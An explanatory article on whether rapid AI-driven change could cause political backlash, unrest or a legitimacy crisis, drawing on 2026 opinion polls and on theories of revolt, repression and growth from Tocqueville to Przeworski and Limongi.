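# Political backlash and unrest from rapid AI-driven change

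## What backlash, unrest and a legitimacy crisis are, and why AI might cause them

Political backlash is organized or widespread opposition to a change, aimed at reversing it or punishing those whom opponents blame for it. The change may be a new technology, a surge of imports, a tax or the remaking of a whole economy. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, French drivers blocked roundabouts over a fuel tax in 2018, and in 2026 American communities voted against data centers, which house the computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Backlash is common in democracies and often leads only to a change of officials. It becomes dangerous when it turns violent or when people stop accepting their country's rules for choosing officials.

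Unrest is collective action outside the routine channels of politics, from mass demonstrations and wildcat strikes to riots, sabotage and armed revolt. Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. The political scientist Cas Mudde, whose 2004 definition most researchers start from, called it a "thin" ideology because it combines equally well with left-wing and right-wing politics. Some backlash is populist, but residents can fight a data center over its noise without blaming a corrupt elite. Legitimacy is the public's belief that those who govern have the right to do so, even when people dislike their decisions. In a legitimacy crisis, so many people lose that belief that they stop accepting the rules as well as the rulers.

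### Unpopular governments and legitimacy crises

Most later work on this difference goes back to the political scientist David Easton, who separated specific support from diffuse support in writings from 1965 and 1975. Specific support is what people give the current authorities in return for what they deliver, and it can collapse in months. Diffuse support is a reserve of goodwill toward the political system that does not depend on any one decision. It forms slowly, much of it in childhood, and lets people tolerate a government they strongly dislike. The two are linked over time, because people who are disappointed for long enough lose their goodwill toward the system itself.

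The United States government was very unpopular in late 2026. Gallup, a polling company, found that only 18% of Americans were satisfied with the direction of the country (Brenan, 2026). In September, 73% told AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, that things were heading in the wrong direction. Voters punished the president's party in the November midterms by taking Congress away from it, and by late November The Economist/YouGov (2026) were asking Americans why the Democrats had won. In Easton's terms, specific support had fallen but the political system still worked. A legitimacy crisis would show in election losers rejecting the count, officials ignoring the courts, or police declining to enforce the law.

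Polls on the national mood are a poor guide to which of the two is under way. In December 2020, 62% of respondents in the AP-NORC series said the country was heading in the wrong direction, well below the 2026 figure. A month later a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying an election, which is much closer to rejecting the rules than anything in the 2026 midterms.

### From a shock to an effect on the technology

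A backlash against a technology starts with a shock, a change in prices, jobs or daily life that people did not choose. The shock causes both losses and fears of loss, and the fears can be much greater than the losses. People then blame a company, a government, foreigners, or nobody. Those who blame somebody need a way to act, such as voting, protest, sabotage or revolt. The state responds by making concessions, compensating people, ignoring them or repressing them. That response affects the technology, which may slow down, move elsewhere, or go ahead under new rules.

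The chain can break at any link and usually breaks before the end. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed people at different points along it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared a loss he had not yet suffered, picturing self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, blamed the president, who in her view lets AI companies do whatever they want. Whether either of them goes further depends partly on relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they deserve and what they think they can get, and partly on which political channels are open to them.

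Some technologies provoke backlash more readily than others. *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) draws on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who distinguishes technologies that enable new tasks from those that replace workers in existing ones. The telescope enabled new tasks and put few people out of work, while the power loom replaced hand-loom weavers, who fought it. According to Frey, people judge progress by how it affects their incomes, so AI should meet resistance to the extent that it replaces people.

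The later links are harder to predict. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a familiar cycle in which advocates promote a new tool, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and lawmakers regulate based on the evidence. Cars and television roughly followed this cycle. But the account assumes that the government responds to the public and that the public wants regulation rather than a ban, and it barely allows for sabotage or revolt.

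### How fast is too fast

People often say that AI is arriving too fast for society to absorb. The claim needs a point of comparison, which could be the length of a career, the time between elections or the time it takes to pass a law.

The same total change does far more damage to careers when it happens within a fraction of a working life. Suppose that people work for forty years and that the members of an occupation are spread evenly by age. If the occupation disappears over forty years, retirement alone can empty it, provided nobody new joins. If it disappears over ten years, about a quarter of its members will retire in time and the other three-quarters must find different work. Over two years, the figures are 5% and 95%. Real workers also quit and retrain, so the effect would be milder than this example implies.

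Whether change is too fast depends on how quickly institutions can respond, and both the pace of change and the speed of institutions can vary. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and the president every four, so they get several chances to steer a change that takes a decade, but may only get to punish politicians afterward for one that takes eighteen months. Laws can be slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, so negotiators had to write rules for a kind of system that the original draft had barely considered. Legislators can act quickly when they are frightened enough. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency over Covid-19.

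By December 2026 AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The speed of progress is easier to see in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI agent did at least as well as a human professional on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, about half a House term, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Effects on the economy lag behind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Forecasters still expect far more change soon. The AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace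 the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That group has long expected faster change than most, but the writer Benjamin Todd, who scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in October, concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. If the AI Futures Project is right, much of the change will fall within the presidential term that ends in January 2029.

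### What people think of AI

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked U.S. adults whether AI's growing presence in everyday life leaves them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

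Most of that rise came in one jump, from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern has stayed within two points of that level since. The 2021 question described AI at more length, but Pew had adopted the present wording before the jump. The jump also came before AI could have put many people out of work, which fits poorly with Frey's view that attitudes follow incomes, unless expected incomes count too. Concern has kept climbing only among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

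Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than fear losing their own. In the June survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, though that share had risen seven points in a year.

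Two polls found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on September 24–28 whether AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% answered too quickly and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% and 2% for February, when 16% chose the "not sure" option. Polls agree less on how far the parties differ. YouGov (2026) found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying too quickly around the start of June, whereas Labow's figures for September are 76% and 54%. The gap may have widened during the campaign, or the two polls may differ in method.

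None of this has kept people from using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, with about one in four adults using a chatbot daily. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that use was rising while opinions of AI were worsening.

Opinion differs greatly between countries. In April and May 2024, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The survey is more than two years old, and Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and better off than the population as a whole, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap. British opinion is closer to American opinion. The essay *Artificial Debates*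 cites a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 69% were concerned about AI and 19% were excited.

### Disliking AI and voting on it

The polls above measure which way opinion leans, not how much the issue matters to people. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey of October 8–12 in which respondents could name several issues as important to their vote. In that survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Economic concerns also lead when people answer without a list of options. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September, 31% named an economic problem, down from 38% in August.

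Senior congressional staff see voters' priorities the same way. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in the spring which three issues would matter most in November; 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centers.

This matters because voters in a general election have to weigh every issue in a single choice. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast and groceries cost too much will most likely vote on groceries, so a politician can ignore her view of AI without losing her vote. The low ranking probably understates AI's weight somewhat, since someone who fears that AI will lead to a layoff or a higher electric bill may answer "the economy". And in a local vote on a single project, such as a data center, voters don't have to weigh the project against other issues.

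Low salience can also change quickly. Sun wrote in April 2026 that AI was rising in importance among American voters faster than any other issue, which is compatible with its low ranking in October because an issue can rise fast from a low base. Neither party has claimed the issue. In Labow's report, 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, and in July Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% agreed with neither on AI policy. *Artificial Debates* expects an opportunistic political force to fill the gap by building a professional movement around the demand to ban AI. It argues that a radical slogan spreads more easily than a proposal for a retraining program, that many voters are already alarmed and lack only a movement to join, and that nobody has made a popular case for building AI. The last two points fit the polls. The first is weaker evidence that such a movement would succeed,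 since many radical slogans have failed when voters cared more about something else.

### AI populism

Such a movement would draw on what Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers AI, calls AI populism. She defines it as a worldview that treats AI as more than a normal technology, as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold this view see AI as something that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing onto an unwilling public for the sake of layoffs and surveillance. It doesn't matter to them whether a chatbot is useful or a driverless taxi is safer. That would help explain why use of AI and dislike of it have risen together.

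Critics reply that people are angry at elites, and at AI only because elites are now selling it. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the writer Brian Merchant, who argues that most people haven't formed a new worldview about AI but see it as an extension of an economy already stacked against them, so "AI populism" is just populism. The essay blames the elites of the English-speaking countries, who it says spent half a century enriching themselves and pushing risk onto everyone else. People in China are more hopeful about AI, which the essay attributes to soaring living standards since 1979 and trust that their rulers will share the gains. The Ipsos figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with others, such as tighter control of public debate and people being used to rapid growth.

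The two positions are closer than they look, since Sun's definition already includes elites, but they differ on what would calm people down. If AI is only the latest target of an old grievance, the shorter working weeks, higher wages and taxes on windfall profits that the essay proposes should ease most of the anger. If people also object to the technology itself, those measures will address only some of their objections. American opinion suggests the second reading. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Higher wages would address the demand for worker protection but not the demand for human control.

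## When grievance turns into revolt

Most people who dislike AI have done nothing about it beyond saying so in polls. Most grievances go no further, so a theory of revolt has to explain why a few grow strong enough that people risk jail over them. Early theorists looked for the answer in people's expectations.

### Expectations that outrun reality

France had been getting richer for decades before the revolution of 1789. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the revolution was strongest in the parts of the country where living standards had improved most. He thought that people put up with a burden while it seems inevitable and find it unbearable once they can imagine life without it.

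The American sociologist James Davies turned this into a general pattern in 1962. In his account, revolt is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. People have learned to expect each year to be better than the last, and their expectations keep climbing after their incomes have turned down. On a graph, incomes trace an upside-down J, so the theory became known as the J-curve. Davies found the pattern before Dorr's Rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. But he started from revolts and looked back for reversals, which can't show how often a reversal leads to nothing. The United States after 1929 fits the curve about as well as any country, and it had no revolution. (Samuel Huntington and Mancur Olson suspected the growth itself, even without a reversal.)

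Ted Gurr, a political scientist, built the fullest version of the theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). Its central idea is relative deprivation, the gap between what people feel they are owed and what they expect to get. The gap may open in several ways. A translator's rates may fall while her idea of fair pay stays the same. A clerk may hear company leaders promise abundance from AI while his own pay doesn't move. A programmer whose salary rose for fifteen years may suddenly find no work, as in Davies's J-curve. Gurr thought that discontented people also had to blame the political system before they would revolt, and that the outcome depended on how much force and organization each side could muster.

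### How well deprivation predicts protest

David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested the link between hardship and collective violence in 1972, using French records from 1830 to 1960. They found that year-to-year changes in food prices and industrial production did not match changes in the amount of violence. Government repression and the struggle for national power, which they tracked partly through elections, predicted violence better.

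One objection to Snyder and Tilly's work is that bread prices measure hardship, not what people feel they deserve. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer had coined the term "relative deprivation" in 1949 because American soldiers' discontent did not match their actual circumstances. Airmen complained more about promotions than military policemen did, although the air corps promoted people much faster. Airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted. Gurr's own statistical work has the same weakness, since he inferred deprivation from trade figures, living costs and news of crop failures.

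Studies that ask people directly find a modest effect. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues combined 210 such studies, covering 186,073 respondents, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, the draft of a review published in 2012. The average correlation between feeling deprived and the measured outcomes, from depression to protest, was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.23 in tests that used reliable questions, asked about feelings of unfairness, and matched group complaints with group behavior and personal complaints with personal behavior. Even a correlation of 0.23 explains only about 5% of the differences in outcomes between people. For collective action, which included approval of political violence as well as taking part in protests, the correlation was about 0.15, or 0.20 when people compared their own group with another and said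 how they felt about it.

Protest may also cause some of the grievance, because people can learn at a protest that they have been cheated. Smith and colleagues analyzed 691 tests that surveyed people once and only 32 that followed them over time, though the effects were about the same size in both sets.

The results on groups matter most for AI. Feeling that one's group is worse off than others better predicts collective behavior, while feeling personally worse off better predicts personal reactions such as stress or petty crime. So a programmer who thinks he failed to keep up will probably retrain, take a worse job, or drink. One who thinks AI companies robbed programmers as a group by training models on their code is more likely to join a protest or movement.

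### Organization and opportunity

Tilly drew a stronger conclusion from the French results. If grievances are common and revolts are rare, he argued, differences in grievance can't explain much about when revolts happen. He pointed instead to whether aggrieved people have organizations, money and leaders, and whether the state looks able to crush them. He also didn't think modernization bred revolution by uprooting people. *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* begins with the revolutions that spread across Europe in 1848. The first truly revolutionary situation that year arose in poor Sicily, well away from the industrial centers of France, Germany and England.

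The sociologist Doug McAdam developed this approach in a 1982 book on the American civil rights movement. Black southerners had plenty of grievances in 1900, but a mass movement came only in the 1950s. By then the cotton economy that had depended on cheap Black labor was in decline, and migration to northern cities had made Black voters worth courting. Churches, Black colleges and the NAACP could supply members, meeting places and leaders. McAdam added that people also had to come to believe they could win.

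Researchers use the term "political opportunity structure" for the features of a political system that make protest easier or harder and more or less likely to succeed. These usually include how open institutions are to outsiders, whether the elite is divided, whether protesters have allies inside it, and how able and willing the state is to use force. Peter Eisinger, who studied 43 American cities in 1968, found that protest was most common in cities that were partly open and partly closed. It was less common where officials listened readily, because people had easier ways to get what they wanted, and where officials never listened, because protest seemed pointless. Herbert Kitschelt later used the same idea to explain why protests against nuclear power took different forms in different countries.

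On this view, the United States of 2026 should see much opposition to AI but little revolt. Residents can speak at zoning hearings, sue, and vote out a county board, all of which are less risky than rioting. The theory's weakness is that almost anything can look like an opportunity after a movement has succeeded. In Iran in 1978, the shah's army was intact and his foreign backers still supported him, yet people went into the streets. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argued that they went because they saw how many others were going.

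### Why revolts surprise people

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join a riot before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, such as the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows because the police can arrest only so many people. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a respectable citizen might have a threshold of 80 or 90.

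In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter because nobody is willing to be the second. The two crowds differ by only one person, but newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

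The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The sudden jump doesn't depend on the neat row of thresholds in the example. Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the riot stalls at about four people out of 100. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. The average person is no angrier in the second crowd, so an opinion poll that reported only averages would miss the difference.

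Granovetter didn't test his model on real riots, and part of its unpredictability comes from the unrealistic assumption that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early or late. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make occasional mistakes, about 3% of the time on average in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because where a riot would have stalled, somebody eventually joined by mistake and kept it growing. The same mistakes can start a movement that has no natural leader. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, they are all eager to act, but each waits for somebody else to go first until one of them acts on impulse. These effects were stronger in larger groups. A country of 340 million people will rarely lack somebody willing to go first, so whether others follow probably matters more.

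The economist Timur Kuran added that people lie about what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes the preference a person would reveal in a secret ballot from the one they declare in public. What people declare depends on how each side rewards or punishes them, which it does more strongly as its supporters increase, and on how uncomfortable they feel betraying their own beliefs. While the opposition looks weak, even people who hate the government praise it. A small event that makes the opposition look a little bigger can bring out those who hate the government most. Their support makes the opposition look bigger still, which can bring out the rest.

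This would explain why so many well-informed people fail to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Kuran notes that so many hidden conflicts come to light after a revolution that a writer can make almost any explanation look convincing. This also makes his own theory hard to test, since nobody can observe the hidden preferences beforehand.

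Americans have little reason to hide their opinion of AI, and nearly two-thirds tell pollsters that it is developing too fast. If a revolt against AI surprised anyone there, it would more likely be because nobody had measured how many people would join than because people had hidden their views. In China, 83% told Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm. Kuran's argument that people hide risky opinions is a reason to trust that figure less, though criticizing a chatbot is much safer there than criticizing the Communist Party.

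### When revolt pays and why promises fail

Economists have asked what people would gain from a revolt that succeeded. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, modeled a society in which a rich elite governs and the poor can threaten revolution. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures at MIT, gives a simple version of the mathematics. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ the share of the economy that a revolt would permanently destroy. Without a revolt, the other citizens divide 1 − θ of the original income among themselves. After a revolt they divide everything that is left, 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

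θ > μ.

Suppose the rich receive $40 of every $100 and the other citizens share $60. If a revolt would destroy $36, those citizens would have $64 to share afterward, so they would gain by revolting. If it would destroy $45, they would have only $55 and would be better off not revolting.

A government can defuse the threat of revolt by taxing the rich and giving the money to the citizens. If the highest tax the citizens would want raises their income from $60 to $70, they should accept it, because a revolt would get them only $64. But the threat exists only when people manage to act together, which they seldom do. Once it passes, the rich have no reason to keep paying, and the citizens know this. So they compare the $64 with an average of their income in years with the tax and years without it. If the threat returns in half of all years, and people value each future year 5% less than the one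 before, the average is about $65 and they accept. If it returns in one year out of twenty, the average is about $61 and they revolt, although the rich would have done better to pay this tax every year than to lose everything.

A government's promises are therefore least credible to people who are usually weak. Citizens can make them more credible by threatening to revolt at the next chance if the money stops, but in Acemoglu's analysis this only partly solves the problem. Giving citizens the vote is more reliable, because with a majority they can set the tax themselves and get the $70 in quiet years too. He sees democracy as a way for an elite to commit itself to promises that nobody would otherwise believe.

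The elite can also choose repression, and will if it is cheap enough. The more unequal the society, the more the rich would lose by giving everyone a vote, and the more they will spend on police and prisons instead. In the model, democracy therefore emerges at moderate levels of inequality, high enough for people to want a revolt but not so high that the elite prefers repression.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined countries that became or stopped being democracies between 1980 and 2000. Conflict between rich and poor played a part in just over half of the moves to democracy, many of them in very unequal countries, and drove fewer than a third of the moves away from it. The vote also seems to guarantee less than the model implies. Acemoglu cites his work with colleagues, which found that democracies collect more in taxes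 but have a much smaller effect on inequality, or none. One explanation he offers is that elites who lose formal power spend more on informal power, such as lobbying. And the model assumes that any revolt succeeds and that those who fight share the gains equally, so it leaves out the problem that Granovetter and Kuran tried to solve.

People in rich democracies can already vote, but they still have to judge whether promises made to them will be kept. A company or politician may offer them a share of AI profits in ten years if they accept disruption now. Whether people should believe the offer depends on what they could do then if the money didn't come.

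### What AI changes

AI could raise the rich's share of income, θ, by moving income from workers to the owners of chips, models and data centers. That would make revolt more tempting. People whose incomes hold steady could also feel more deprived if they watch AI make others very rich, as Stouffer's airmen did when they watched their friends move up.

AI could also make organizing easier. AI agents can write leaflets, translate them, find sympathetic strangers and arrange buses, work that used to take a union or a party. But people decide whether to join by how many others they see joining, and AI can fake images of crowds. Those fakes might start a riot, or they might keep people at home once nobody trusts a video of a crowd. There is no good way yet to tell which effect would be larger.

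The effect on surveillance is better documented. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China, combining a database of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To isolate the technology's effect from other differences between places, the researchers looked at weather that makes protest more likely. It increased protest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. Unrest also strengthened the facial-recognition industry, because the firms that won the contracts went on to innovate more.

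Cameras raise the thresholds described in the earlier theories, because joining a large crowd no longer hides anyone. They also make repression easier, and in the model an elite that can repress people easily offers less. The study covers only China up to 2020 and counts unrest largely through news reports, which a government can censor. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police tracked down some of them afterward, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance may also leave a government less sure of its support, since frightened people hide their views more carefully. Using AI to read private messages would partly reduce that uncertainty.

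*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could take away the main reason the powerful have to bargain with ordinary people. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government funded by taxes on workers gains much more from keeping them educated and healthy than one funded by oil does. If AI could do most human work, companies and governments would earn their income from AI and get no return on schools, wages or unemployment benefits, so *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that they would stop paying for them.

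*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this beyond money. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving people's interests without any coup or rogue machine, and the changes reinforce one another. For example, a state that gets its revenue from AI companies will tend to write laws that suit them. Soldiers probably matter most for revolt. The tsar fell in 1917 after the Petrograd garrison refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them, whereas automated forces would follow whoever controlled them.

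One reply is that many people already have no labor to withhold. Retired Americans do little paid work, yet the federal government spends more on them than on almost anyone else because they vote. This is only partly reassuring about democracies, because the country still depends on retirees' children as workers and police. Norway is a better test. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund for its citizens. Many countries that found oil under weak or autocratic governments did not share the money. This suggests that institutions established before the money arrives can outweigh the incentives. Drago claims less than the title of his essay implies. He said on the Limitless Podcast that the powerful would lose a strong economic incentive to care about ordinary people, but that this didn't guarantee neglect.

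Partial automation could increase some workers' power. If AI does most office work, the electricians who keep the data centers running can do more damage by stopping work than they could before. An economy that needs few human workers might also lose less in an uprising, since the machines could keep running under new owners. In the revolt condition, that lowers μ and makes revolt more worthwhile. But people benefit only if they can win, and the combination of surveillance and automated force makes that less likely.

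People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days, while studios still needed them, and won a contract that barred companies from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The contract ran for three years, after which the writers would have to rely on the threat of another strike.

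## Whether rapid growth destabilizes governments

The economist Mancur Olson (1963) argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* that fast economic growth was more likely to bring upheaval than stability. He was disagreeing with American officials who, after the Second World War, gave aid to poor countries partly because they believed prosperity would keep those countries peaceful and out of communist hands. His argument bears on whether workers who lose bargaining power to AI would put up with it if the economy grew fast enough.

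### Losers and the newly rich

Growth moves people between jobs, places and classes, and in Olson's view this weakens the families, castes and guilds that used to hold them in place. Some drop to a lower class because their skills have lost value. Others get rich quickly and find that the old elite still holds the offices and looks down on them. Both groups have reason to resent the existing order, and growth also crowds them into cities, where agitators can reach them easily.

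Olson also thought that fast growth could make most people poorer. For example, five households might earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 before a boom, and $18,000, $27,000, $36,000, $60,000 and $159,000 after it. Average income has risen by half, from $40,000 to $60,000, but three of the five households earn less, and the middle one has lost $4,000. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay that borrows Olson's title, gives two more reasons. A country has to consume less today to pay for new factories, and prices in a boom often rise faster than wages. Countries new to industry also lack unemployment insurance and other help for people whose incomes fall.

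His examples included Russia before 1917, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia between the world wars, which had both the strongest economy in central Europe and a large communist vote. Like Davies with his J-curve, he started with upheavals and then looked at what had preceded them.

Olson's claim was narrower than his title suggests. He thought it absurd to explain instability by growth alone. In a footnote, he added that his thesis fit poor, traditional societies much better than rich ones. He thought it fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least of all, because their institutions had developed amid rapid change.

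### Huntington's three ratios

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, listed nine ways in which growth destabilizes a country, most of them from Olson. But he thought that growth mattered less than what he called social mobilization, the spread of city life, schooling, literacy and mass media, which shows people new ways to live and makes them want more. He summed up his argument in three ratios:

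social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

Social frustration is what people feel when economic development, meaning a country's capacity to give them what they have come to want, falls short. People who lack mobility opportunities, which are chances to get ahead without politics, such as a better job or a move to the city, turn to political participation and make demands on the government. Political institutionalization is the degree to which parties, legislatures and other bodies are established enough to take in those demands and work out compromises. Without such bodies, the demands turn into riots, coups and revolts.

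Substituting each ratio into the next gives

instability = mobilization ÷ (development × mobility × institutionalization).

In Huntington's ratios, frustration is people's wants divided by economic development, so growth by itself calms a country. Growth destabilizes a country when it raises people's wants faster than their incomes. If wants double while incomes rise by half, frustration rises by a third, and the country needs a third more mobility or institutional strength to stay as stable as before. Huntington gave no units for any of these terms, so the ratios are closer to a checklist than to a formula anyone could calculate.

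Data from the 1950s gave little support to Olson's argument that rapid growth is destabilizing. Across 53 countries, the correlation between growth and deaths from domestic violence was −0.43, meaning that faster-growing countries tended to be less violent. Among 34 poorer countries it was −0.07, which is close to zero. The gap between wants and incomes was more closely related to instability. In one study that Huntington cites, only two of 36 countries with a wide gap were highly stable, while only six of 26 with a narrow gap were highly unstable. Elizabeth Ann Kelley found a weaker link in the same direction in her thesis at Michigan State University.

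### Iran and East Asia

Iran became the standard example of Huntington's argument ten years after he published it. Between the censuses of 1956 and 1976, literacy rose from about 15% to nearly half the population, and Tehran's population tripled to about 4.5 million. Incomes also rose fast, especially after oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, so the first ratio may not have got much worse until inflation took off and the government cut spending in 1977. The evidence on mobility is mixed. The boom created many jobs for engineers and officials, but the universities turned away most applicants.

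Huntington's third ratio fits Iran best. In 1975 the shah replaced the legal parties with a single party, and his government began fining and jailing bazaar merchants for charging high prices. People had few places left to take their complaints except the mosques and the bazaar, and revolutionaries organized largely through both. In his 2006 foreword to Huntington's book, Francis Fukuyama calls Iran the most notable case of mobilization outrunning institutions. But *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) puts the peak of Iran's income per person in 1976, two years before the mass protests, so we can't tell from Iran whether growth or the end of growth destabilized the government.

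South Korea's income per person rose more than fivefold between 1961 and 1987, according to Przeworski and Limongi, and Taiwan's rose about eightfold between 1952 and 1990. China's economy grew by roughly 8% per person a year for three decades after 1980. None of the three states collapsed, though South Korea and China had serious unrest. South Korean troops killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980, and mass demonstrations in 1987 forced the government to allow a free presidential election. In China, protests broke out in 1989 after a year in which prices rose by nearly 20%, as Olson might have expected, and the army killed protesters in Beijing. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies with their armies and bureaucracies intact, and in both countries the old ruling party won the first free presidential election.

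Huntington's ratios offer a plausible explanation. South Korea and Taiwan gave tenant farmers land around 1950, and their export factories then hired the farmers' children, so incomes and opportunities kept up with wants. China let well over 100 million villagers take work in the cities. Its Communist Party had members in nearly every village and workplace, and survived even mass layoffs in state firms. All three governments also jailed opponents, which the ratios leave out. Kelley found that repression often seemed to prevent unrest as well as end it, and proposed adding repression to the model.

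Institutional strength is much easier to judge in hindsight. Huntington rated the Soviet Union as politically developed as the United States and Britain, but it collapsed in 1991. Fukuyama concedes that it looked strong almost until the end, although many people, including some at the top of the party, no longer believed in its legitimacy.

### What the statistical tests found

Przeworski and Limongi counted every change between democracy and dictatorship in 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. The chance that a democracy would fall in a given year was 5.2% if incomes had dropped the year before and 1.6% if they had grown. Democracies were, if anything, safer after growth of more than 5% (1.3%) than after slower growth (1.7%). Dictatorships also fell less often after growth than after a decline. Growth further back than one year made no difference. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that the idea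 that rapid growth destabilizes governments was "simply false".

Wealth protected democracies even better than growth did. No democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars, a little over $18,000 today, although such countries went through a combined 252 years of falling incomes. The data end in 1990, before elected leaders in Hungary and Turkey began to weaken democracy from inside, which is harder to count than a coup. The method also has a major limitation, because it treats one dictatorship replacing another as no change and so records the Iranian revolution as stability.

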